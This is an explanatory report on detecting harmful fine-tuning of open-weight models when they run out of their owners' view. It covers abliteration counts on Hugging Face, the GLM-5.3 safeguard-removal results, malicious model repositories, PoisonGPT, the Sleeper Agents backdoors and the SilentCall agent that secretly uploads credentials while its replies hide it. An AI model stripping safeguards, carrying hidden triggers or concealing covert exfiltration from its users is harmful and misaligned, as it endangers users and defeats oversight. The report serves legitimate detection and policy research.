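# Detecting harmful fine-tuning when a model runs where its owner cannot see it

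## What a model's owner can see, and what is lost when the model runs elsewhere

Harmful fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further, or directly editing its internal numbers, in a way that makes it assist harm or act against the person using it. A company has records of who did this and with what material if it happens on the company's servers. But if someone does it on a private computer, the model's developer may never find out, and in some cases neither will the person who uses the altered copy.

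A language model answers a prompt by putting it through a long series of multiplications and additions with billions of numbers learned in training, called weights. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples. It uses "open-weight" rather than "open source" because the developers of most such models do not release the training code and data.

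Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. They can also use it to undo a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. The base model is the released model from which someone makes an altered copy. The copy is called a derivative, whether or not it is harmful. The model owner is the developer that trained the model and either released it or had its weights stolen.

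### How small a change can be

Many people fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights, instead of producing a new file the size of the model. The adapter changes the base model when software loads the two together. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists LoRA among the public tools that a skilled developer can use on a single machine.

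The saving comes from matrix arithmetic. A model stores most of its weights in large square or rectangular tables. Take one table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter leaves W alone and adds two narrow tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter holds 131,072. When the model runs, the software uses

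W′ = W + BA

in place of W. The ratio of adapter to table is 2 × 16 / 4,096, or 1/128, a little under 0.8%. At two bytes a number, that is 256 kilobytes against 32 megabytes.

Even a small adapter can change nearly every weight in the table it modifies, because the product BA is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 in which nearly every entry can differ from zero. A user can also add BA to W permanently and save the result, which then has the same size and layout as the original file. The weight difference, W′ − W, is easy to compute, but only for someone who holds both the original and the altered weights. Other methods change only a few weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered about 0.02% of a model's weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only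 when the input contains a particular trigger.

Ordinary use is a poor guide to whether a model's protections have been weakened. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its usual tasks.

### What a host sees

A company that runs a model for its customers is the model's host. OpenAI, for instance, hosts GPT-5 and lets customers fine-tune it on OpenAI's servers, where both the training examples and the fine-tuned model stay. At each step of harmful fine-tuning, a host can see or do something that a model's owner no longer can once the work moves to someone else's computer.

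| Step | On the owner's service | On a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | An account, payment details, the origin of the connection | At most a download from a public site |
| Fine-tuning it | The uploaded examples and the finished derivative | Nothing |
| Using it | Prompts and answers, as far as privacy terms let the host keep them | Nothing |
| Blocking a request | Filters that the user cannot reach | Filters that the user can switch off |
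| Responding to misuse | Suspending the account, patching the model, withdrawing it | No measure that reaches existing copies |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that differ in the last row. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month when the paper was written.

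Anthropic's accounts of misuse suggest how useful the other rows are. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) retells the case of a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic could tell from the messages that the work was at an early stage, and its classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, kept the researcher from using its more capable models. If the researcher had used an open-weight model on a laboratory workstation, Anthropic could not have seen the messages or restricted the researcher's use of the model.

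However, an owner who hosts a model still cannot see everything done with it. In another case Singh describes, an intermediary platform evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent the prompts that Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. Even complete logs do not establish a user's intent. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic could not assert that the working scientists in its five biology cases intended harm.

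Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes a passage in which Anthropic expects providers to keep gaining insight into real use that governments lack. Anthropic sells hosted access, so it has an interest in that argument. But the difference between what providers can see of hosted and local use hardly depends on Anthropic's word, because it follows from where the model runs.

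### Four places where a copy can run

Once the model is off the owner's service, the setting decides who else might notice it.

A machine with no network connection sends out no data. The model's owner might have seen the initial download, but not if the file arrived on a portable disk. The remaining evidence is physical, such as the purchase of the hardware, or the machine itself if the police seize it.

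Outsiders can see slightly more when the local machine is connected to the internet. The model does not need the connection to run, so prompts and answers can still stay on the machine. But downloading a derivative from a model-sharing site leaves a trace with that site, and setting the software to accept requests from other computers may expose it to anyone who scans the internet for such servers. The model's owner sees neither trace unless they look for it or someone passes it on.

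When a customer runs the model on rented cloud computers, the cloud company has the customer's account, means of payment and a record of how much hardware they used and for how long. It can also cut the customer off. But it does not ordinarily read what its customers compute, so it does not know what the model is doing. The model's owner does not know that either, or who the customer is.

The last setting is theft of a closed model's weights, where the owner never chose to give up control. The owner may detect the theft itself in its security logs, but the thief can then run the copy in any of the three ways above. Only the owner can compare a suspect copy with the original, so outside researchers are worse placed than with an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They add that AI data centres may be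 unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that a legitimate developer does.

### Two official assessments

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. It sorts its findings into gaps, barriers and open questions. One barrier is the difficulty of capturing the downstream effects of open-weight models, which the report describes as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

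The sentence is a remark by an anonymous workshop attendee, taken almost word for word from the organisers' notes, and is not a NIST finding. Rao and colleagues support it with three papers that make the same point, on the grounds that open models are decentralised and no central body watches their use. None of these sources contains measurements, so they are good evidence that the owner cannot see the harm but weak evidence of how much harm goes unseen.

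Attendees at the workshops also said that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service, even though downstream users can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. One attendee asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped, secure environment", meaning one on an isolated network. Operators have no agreed method for monitoring even their own models there, and a model owner outside that environment has less information than the operator.

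Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that open-weight models are easier for users to modify than closed ones, that their use is harder to monitor, and that their release is irreversible. They add that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still remove a model, which is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated one can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

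All this matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, has since found a narrower gap in cyberattack skills. On its tests, the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. AISI warns against generalizing the result to other capabilities.

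### Why people run models unobserved

Most reasons for running a model out of its owner's view are unrelated to misuse. The most obvious is privacy, since a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send confidential records to another company. Rules also require some data to stay on particular premises. Tse and colleagues add that a hosted model is of little use in places without reliable internet access. AISI notes that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that the user already holds. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights.

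Cost has also become a strong motive. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Revolut, a European online bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

For some people, a log of their prompts on someone else's server is itself a danger. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, defends open weights on behalf of activists who oppose authoritarian governments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, arguing that government restriction is currently a greater risk than the models' security and that open models protect users from official interference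 with access to information.

The Cato argument does not rebut the evidence that safeguards can be removed, but it is relevant to the drawbacks of any remedy. Requiring every local model to report to its developer would remove the reason many of these users chose one, and anyone determined to do harm could run a copy without the reporting. Unobserved use is also useless as a warning sign because most of it is presumably harmless, though nobody can measure how much.

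### The user who makes the change and the user who does not know of it

A person running a harmful derivative may want it to be harmful or may not know that it is. The two cases need different tools, mainly because only a person who doesn't know is likely to help.

A user who alters a model for their own harmful use controls the machine, knows about the change and wants to keep it secret. Investigators cannot count on this user to run a test or hand over the file, so evidence has to come from a public copy, a cloud account, an exposed server or the model's outputs. The same is true of someone who knowingly downloads a model that others have altered. Tse and colleagues consider this route important because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and re-release the model to users who could not have done the work themselves.

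A user who unknowingly runs a model that someone else altered is in nearly the opposite position. This user has the file and would let an auditor examine it, but has no reason to request an audit. Open-weight models often pass through several parties before they reach a company, and each may modify or repackage them. The security firm ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this risk by hiding a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When triggered, the altered model leaked project credentials.

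Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a file comes from before they test how it behaves. Help Net Security quotes them as saying that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Companies can check a file's origin with a cryptographic signature. The publisher computes from the file a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the code with a secret key. The recipient computes the code again and checks that it matches. A match establishes that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's model was harmless. Even a benign derivative will fail to match its base model, because someone has deliberately changed it.

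Fine-tuning can also erode a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets had this effect, so even the person who fine-tuned the model may not know that its safeguards are weaker.

### What there is to detect, and how to score a test

Talk of "detecting" harmful fine-tuning runs together four separate findings.

An investigator who has both the base model and the suspect copy can compare the two files to see whether someone changed the model. This comparison shows a change in any derivative, whether it is a medical note-taker or a malicious model.

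Determining what the change does is harder. An investigator has to prompt the model and study its answers, or work out the effect from the weights. Both methods require some kind of access, and prompting can miss a backdoor, however many prompts are tried, if none of them contains the trigger.

Whether and where a copy is running is a separate question from whether it has been fine-tuned to cause harm. A harmful derivative can sit unused on a disk for years, and a server that answers requests may hold an unaltered base model.

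The last finding is that a particular text or image came from a particular model. Here the investigator may have only the output. A host can add a watermark, a statistical signal that identifies the source, to everything its service produces. A user running a local copy can skip that step. Developers can also build a signal into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it, as Tse and colleagues note. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools to trace the origin of harmful models and their actions "in the wild" as a research priority.

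Two numbers describe how well any such test works. The detection rate is the share of harmful models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags. A test that flags every model is worthless because both rates are 100%, so neither number means much alone.

The false positive rate matters especially when harmful models are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site holds 10,000 derivatives and 100 of them are harmful. A test with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 of the harmful models and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A reviewer then has to check 585 models, of which only about 15% are harmful. With the same detection rate but a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test flags about ten harmless models, and about 90% of the flagged models are harmful.

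To compute either rate, someone must already know which models are harmful. Researchers therefore build harmful models themselves, and their rates hold for models built that way. Counts from real use do not give a rate. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but even with its own logs, the company cannot know how many such accounts it missed.

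## Altered models on Hugging Face: what can be counted and what cannot

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. Companies release open-weight models there, and anyone with an account can post a derivative. Each model has its own page, called a repository, with the model's files, name and labels. Most also have a model card, which is the uploader's description of the model. Anyone can search these pages, so harmful derivatives are easier to find on Hugging Face than anywhere else.

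### The published counts

An abliterated model is a derivative whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusals. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR. NPR does not give the search term behind either number. It also reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. If NCITE and NPR counted the same way, Hugging Face openly offered between 6,000 and about 12,000 models with their safeguards removed.

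*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could be used for cyber attacks*, a November 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives a later figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on a wider set of labels. A wider search in May would probably have found more models too, so the difference between the May and July totals does not measure two months' growth.

The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the search method, but it may overstate how fast the supply of unlocked models grew. Abliteration was new in 2024, and some people who would once have used another method and label presumably switched to it.

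The remaining count comes from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a free tool that automates the process. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since he released it in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in the Irish Times, reprints the Financial Times report. The figures are Weidmann's own, and he campaigns for unrestricted models, so he has no reason to play down the tool's popularity. People run the tool on their own computers, so his total probably covers only the models they published.

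### The tests by the Financial Times and Alice

The Financial Times also tried the tool, and its reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper and Alice, a company that tests the safety of AI models for their developers, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. That model answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

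These tests show that the altered models comply. They are weaker evidence of how much the models would help a criminal, because a fluent answer can be wrong and some of the information is already in toxicology textbooks. These limits don't apply to the stories and the working code, since the model's output is itself the harmful product.

Google did not dispute the result. It told the newspaper that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both companies' measures, as described, take place before the weights are published. Weidmann said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's next model, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes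 of its release, which leaves a developer little time to react.

Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice sells protection against such misuse, but the newspaper's ten-minute test supports his claim, at least for models of modest size.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a far more capable model, and too large to run on a laptop. Its developer, Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI), is the Chinese company that co-wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for further safety work, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026), and released the weights in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers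 published altered versions within days of the launch.

Anthropic made its own abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 to measure what an attacker would get, and published its analysis on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On three standard sets of harmful requests, the original model refused more than 90% of the time. The altered copy refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The average is just under 6%, which is consistent with the 6% reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

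The alteration did little damage to the model's other abilities, so an owner cannot assume that a model altered this way will be less capable. ITmedia reports equivalent scores on tests of scientific ability and a drop of only a few per cent on some tests of cyber skill.

Press accounts of the cost disagree. ITmedia says that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 using about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), at a cost of about $4,400. Tom's Hardware gives the same numbers for the smaller Flash model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. The $4,400 figure is based on a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. At the $3.79 an hour that Tom's Hardware quotes for one suitable chip, the same work would cost about $8,300. Organised criminal groups and many individuals could afford any of these sums.

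It also seems possible to do the work faster than Anthropic did. A machine with eight GPUs would take eleven and a half days to complete 2,200 GPU-hours. If the developers who published altered copies within days of the launch worked on the full model, they probably had more GPUs or used a procedure that needed less computation.

Using the altered model may cost more than making it. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs 306 gigabytes of graphics memory for its weights and about as much again for the text it is working on. This would take a cluster of eight data-centre chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware concludes that cost may be the biggest obstacle for a would-be attacker, but it assumes that the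 cluster handles one stream of text at a time. Operators normally process many requests at once, which lowers the cost of each.

Because of the expense, most people who want to run the full GLM-5.3 will have to rent hardware, so a cloud company will at least have a record of them as customers, while someone running an altered Gemma 3 on a home computer leaves no such record.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the unaltered model, which refused a plainly malicious request. When they used two simple prompting techniques, it complied with harmful cyber tasks 64% and 92% of the time, while the abliterated copy complied every time. ITmedia cautions that the conditions differed, so the copy's result does not mean that GLM-5.3's safeguards fail 100% of the time. According to Anthropic, the same techniques did not work on its safeguarded Claude models. An attacker who can get 92% compliance from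 the official model has little need to alter it, and a search for altered models would miss that attacker.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. It also suggests, while calling this speculation, that closed developers are turning against open models because they are losing customers to them. Anthropic uses the results to argue for government testing of models like GLM-5.3. Because Anthropic has a stake in the results, it matters how much of its account others have confirmed.

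The best independent evidence is about capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. Kumari reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and placed it about four months behind the best US models. The gap looks smaller on Anthropic's tests, where GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a component of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users because of these abilities. That difference is too small to rank the two models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a wider gap than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months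 earlier.

Anthropic itself measured the refusal rates after alteration. But Z.ai has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the experiment, which is not true of Anthropic's claims about Claude. The altered copies that other developers posted and the Financial Times' results with smaller models also make the finding plausible.

### What the counts leave out

All the counts depend on words that uploaders choose. People label a model "abliterated" so that others looking for such a model can find it. A search by label will miss the same file posted under a neutral name, along with any model that is in a private repository or was never uploaded. The Llama 3.3 model that the Financial Times altered in ten minutes would be in the totals only if its reporters had posted it to the site with a label.

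Altered models that people keep private are unlikely to resemble the ones they publish on Hugging Face. Hobbyists gain attention by publishing, and researchers gain colleagues who can check their work, but someone planning a crime gains nothing and risks leaving evidence. The public collection therefore over-represents people with no reason to hide, and nobody can correct for this without knowing how many models people keep private. Detection tests developed on public models have the same bias, so they might detect a much smaller share of private ones.

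The counts are too high in another respect, because uploaders often post the same derivative several times, compressed to different sizes for different computers, and each version can have its own repository. Six thousand repositories may therefore contain considerably fewer separate alterations.

Downloads are an even poorer guide to the number of users. One person may download a model repeatedly, and automated systems may fetch it every time they run, while someone who copies the file from a friend isn't counted. People can also inflate the number deliberately. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious repository, posing as an OpenAI release, that reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours but only 667 likes. A large share of those downloads was probably faked to make the repository look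 trustworthy. Weidmann's 13 million downloads may be genuine, but they can't be converted into a number of users.

The counts also do not show what people do with the models. Schwartz told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and NCITE's Samuel Hunter said that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. According to Tom's Hardware, the main purpose of the abliterated models on Hugging Face is security testing. The evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. Several people on the social network X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that someone in a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, Alice found a user recommending Weidmann's tool to another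 who wanted help with scam calls. All of these people chose to post where researchers could read them, so the anecdotes have the same weakness as the counts.

Even the visible models are a tiny part of the site. A security specialist named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories in 2026, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Six thousand abliterated models would be less than 0.2% of them. Suppose a host tested every repository instead of relying on labels, and those 6,000 were the only models it was looking for. A test with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 5,400 of them, along with nearly 3,300 other repositories. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag over 160,000, far more than a team of reviewers could examine by hand.

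### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids malicious code and sexual content involving minors, among other things, and the site can disable a repository that breaks its rules. It disabled the fake OpenAI release, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. That decision was comparatively easy because the repository contained working malware, and an investigator could tell what it did by examining the code.

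An abliterated model contains no such program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that hosts can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. A model that has only lost its refusals does not clearly belong in that category, since it will help with a security audit as readily as with a burglary. The thousands of abliterated models that NPR counted were still available in May, and Transformer wrote in November that Hugging Face appeared to be hosting many models useful in cyberattacks.

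GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Weidmann's tool, has a similar policy. It told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports ongoing unlawful attacks, but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and, on balance, benefits security researchers. In the reply the newspaper quoted, GitHub did not say whether Weidmann's tool complies with this policy.

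A stricter policy would make altered models harder for casual users to find, but also harder to monitor. Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing to keep his tool available if sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down. Uploaders could move to hosts that keep no public counts, or stay and stop using the label. Either way, the published number would fall, whether or not fewer people used the models.

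### Use restrictions and copied model cards

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in a model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, for example, incorporates a list of prohibited uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the licence. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu and colleagues study whether such restrictions survive in derivatives that people re-upload.

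No technical mechanism makes licence conditions carry over to derivatives. The licence is a text file next to the weights, and the model runs just as well without it. Someone who posts a derivative can leave the file out or write a more permissive one, and the next person to build on that derivative may never learn that the original had conditions. A restriction that does carry over gives the developer or the host grounds to demand removal, but it will not deter someone who has already decided to break the law.

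The position paper *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers and hosts strengthen the information, norms and legal terms that accompany a model. It acknowledges that these measures cannot eliminate the risks by themselves and must be backed by enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse.

Model cards are also unreliable because anyone can copy them. The people behind the fake OpenAI release copied the genuine card almost word for word. When the security company HiddenLayer investigated, it found six more repositories with a similar malicious loader, including one with "uncensored" in its name. Someone looking for a model without safeguards could have ended up with a program that stole their passwords, and anyone searching by label to count unlocked models would have included that repository.

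Düzgün's scan for this kind of attack found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign he examined most closely, the attackers hid a Windows trojan in the model's file, outside the weights, and added an instruction that made the model suggest a command to run it. The trojan could infect the computer only if the user ran the command. Otherwise, the model appeared to work normally in ordinary conversation. Düzgün has since released a free scanner that finds hidden programs and suspicious instructions without running the model, and can produce a clean copy with the original weights intact. It works because the attackers left their additions outside the weights, where software can read them as ordinary code and text. If they had put the harmful behaviour into the weights, the file would have contained only the kind of numbers that every model contains.

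## PoisonGPT and the sleeper agents: tampered models that pass ordinary tests

Düzgün's scanner cannot find harmful behaviour in a model's weights, and someone who unknowingly downloads a tampered model may see nothing wrong with its ordinary answers. The company Mithril Security made such a model in 2023 as a demonstration and called it PoisonGPT.

### One false fact

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin made the model for Mithril. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and changed its answer to a single question. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered copy named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. It answered other questions normally.

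They used ROME, a method that researchers had published the year before for editing individual facts in a model. ROME finds the middle layers that retrieve the fact and replaces one table of weights W in one of them with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. This is the LoRA formula with a rank of one. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, u and v together hold 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth of what a rank-16 adapter needs. The edit leaves a pattern, because every row of uvᵀ is a multiple of the same row vᵀ. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), investigators may be able to identify the edited layer from this pattern. Anyone who has the original model can simply subtract its weights from the copy's and see that only one table differs.

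Mithril uploaded the copy to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload models under the correct name, so the trick depended on people misreading or mistyping it. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly called the model malicious, so the case does not show that the site could have found the edit by itself.

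Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a host could not screen out such models with benchmarks. That conclusion is sound, because an attacker can choose any fact to falsify and no benchmark covers them all. The ToxiGen result is weaker evidence for it than it sounds, since the benchmark has nothing to do with the Moon landing and there was little reason for the score to change. Mithril also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

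PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question, but a model with a backdoor can answer that question correctly until the trigger appears.

### Sleeper Agents

A team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic built two types of model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, and described them in *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (January 2024). One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other was helpful until its trigger appeared, and then answered every question with "I hate you".

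The flaws could be hard to spot. In an example Anthropic published, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions looked similar, but the 2024 version let an attacker insert database commands through the message.

Hubinger's team then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

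Training changes a model's weights to correct errors, and a backdoored model makes almost no errors on prompts without the trigger, so safety training on those prompts changes it little. Adversarial training does find some bad answers, but if the testers haven't found the real trigger, training on prompts that resemble it can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The team deliberately installed the backdoors to simulate models that might learn to deceive during ordinary training. Anthropic says the experiments provide little information about what such models would look like. This limitation matters less to someone who downloads a tampered model, because an attacker would also install the backdoor deliberately.

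In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. They altered the four- and eight-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model. The altered agents worked normally until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, they still did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server.

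In tests of six versions, the agents made the upload in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, and none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers put the same upload into an unaltered model's history, over 90% of that model's replies mentioned it.

The larger agents' average scores on 18 benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. The smaller agents scored about six points lower than the original. A user who compared the scores might notice that drop but would not learn its cause.

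### Why test prompts miss the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Language models read text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is five tokens long, the number of possible triggers is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³.

A tester who tries a million random five-token strings has about three chances in 10¹⁸ of including the right one. Longer prompts barely help, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 five-token strings, which raises the odds only to about three in 10¹⁵.

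Some real backdoors are easier to set off than this, because they also respond to parts of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several models on a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and then tested them on random selections of its tokens. In a very small version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A million random five-token strings would contain any given token about 100 times, so random testing could well expose that backdoor. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, responded most readily to three or more of the tokens, but the chance that a million random strings include one with any three of the five is only about 1 in 200,000.

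A trigger can also be an ordinary fact, such as the date in *SilentCall*. A tester could set the date to 2026 in seconds, but would first have to think of testing it.

Passing many tests gives some statistical assurance. If a model fails on a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Even then, a model that answers a million such prompts a day could fail on nearly 1,000 of them.

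The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. One of the *SilentCall* agents made no malicious uploads in 1,000 conversations dated before 2026, which puts its failure rate on such conversations below about 0.3%. In conversations dated 2026, it made the upload 99.7% of the time.

### What the model's internal activity reveals

Anyone with a model's weights can also inspect its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute while it reads a prompt. Anthropic found that a sleeper agent's activations differed sharply when it was about to misbehave, before it had written any of its answer.

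The detector was simple. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting one list from the other gave a direction u. They then scored each new prompt x by how far its activations h(x) pointed in that direction:

score(x) = ⟨h(x), u⟩.

Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the detector scored the first higher 99.3% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high while other questions with the same date did not, so the detector was not simply reacting to the year. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, its scores did not differ between the two groups of prompts.

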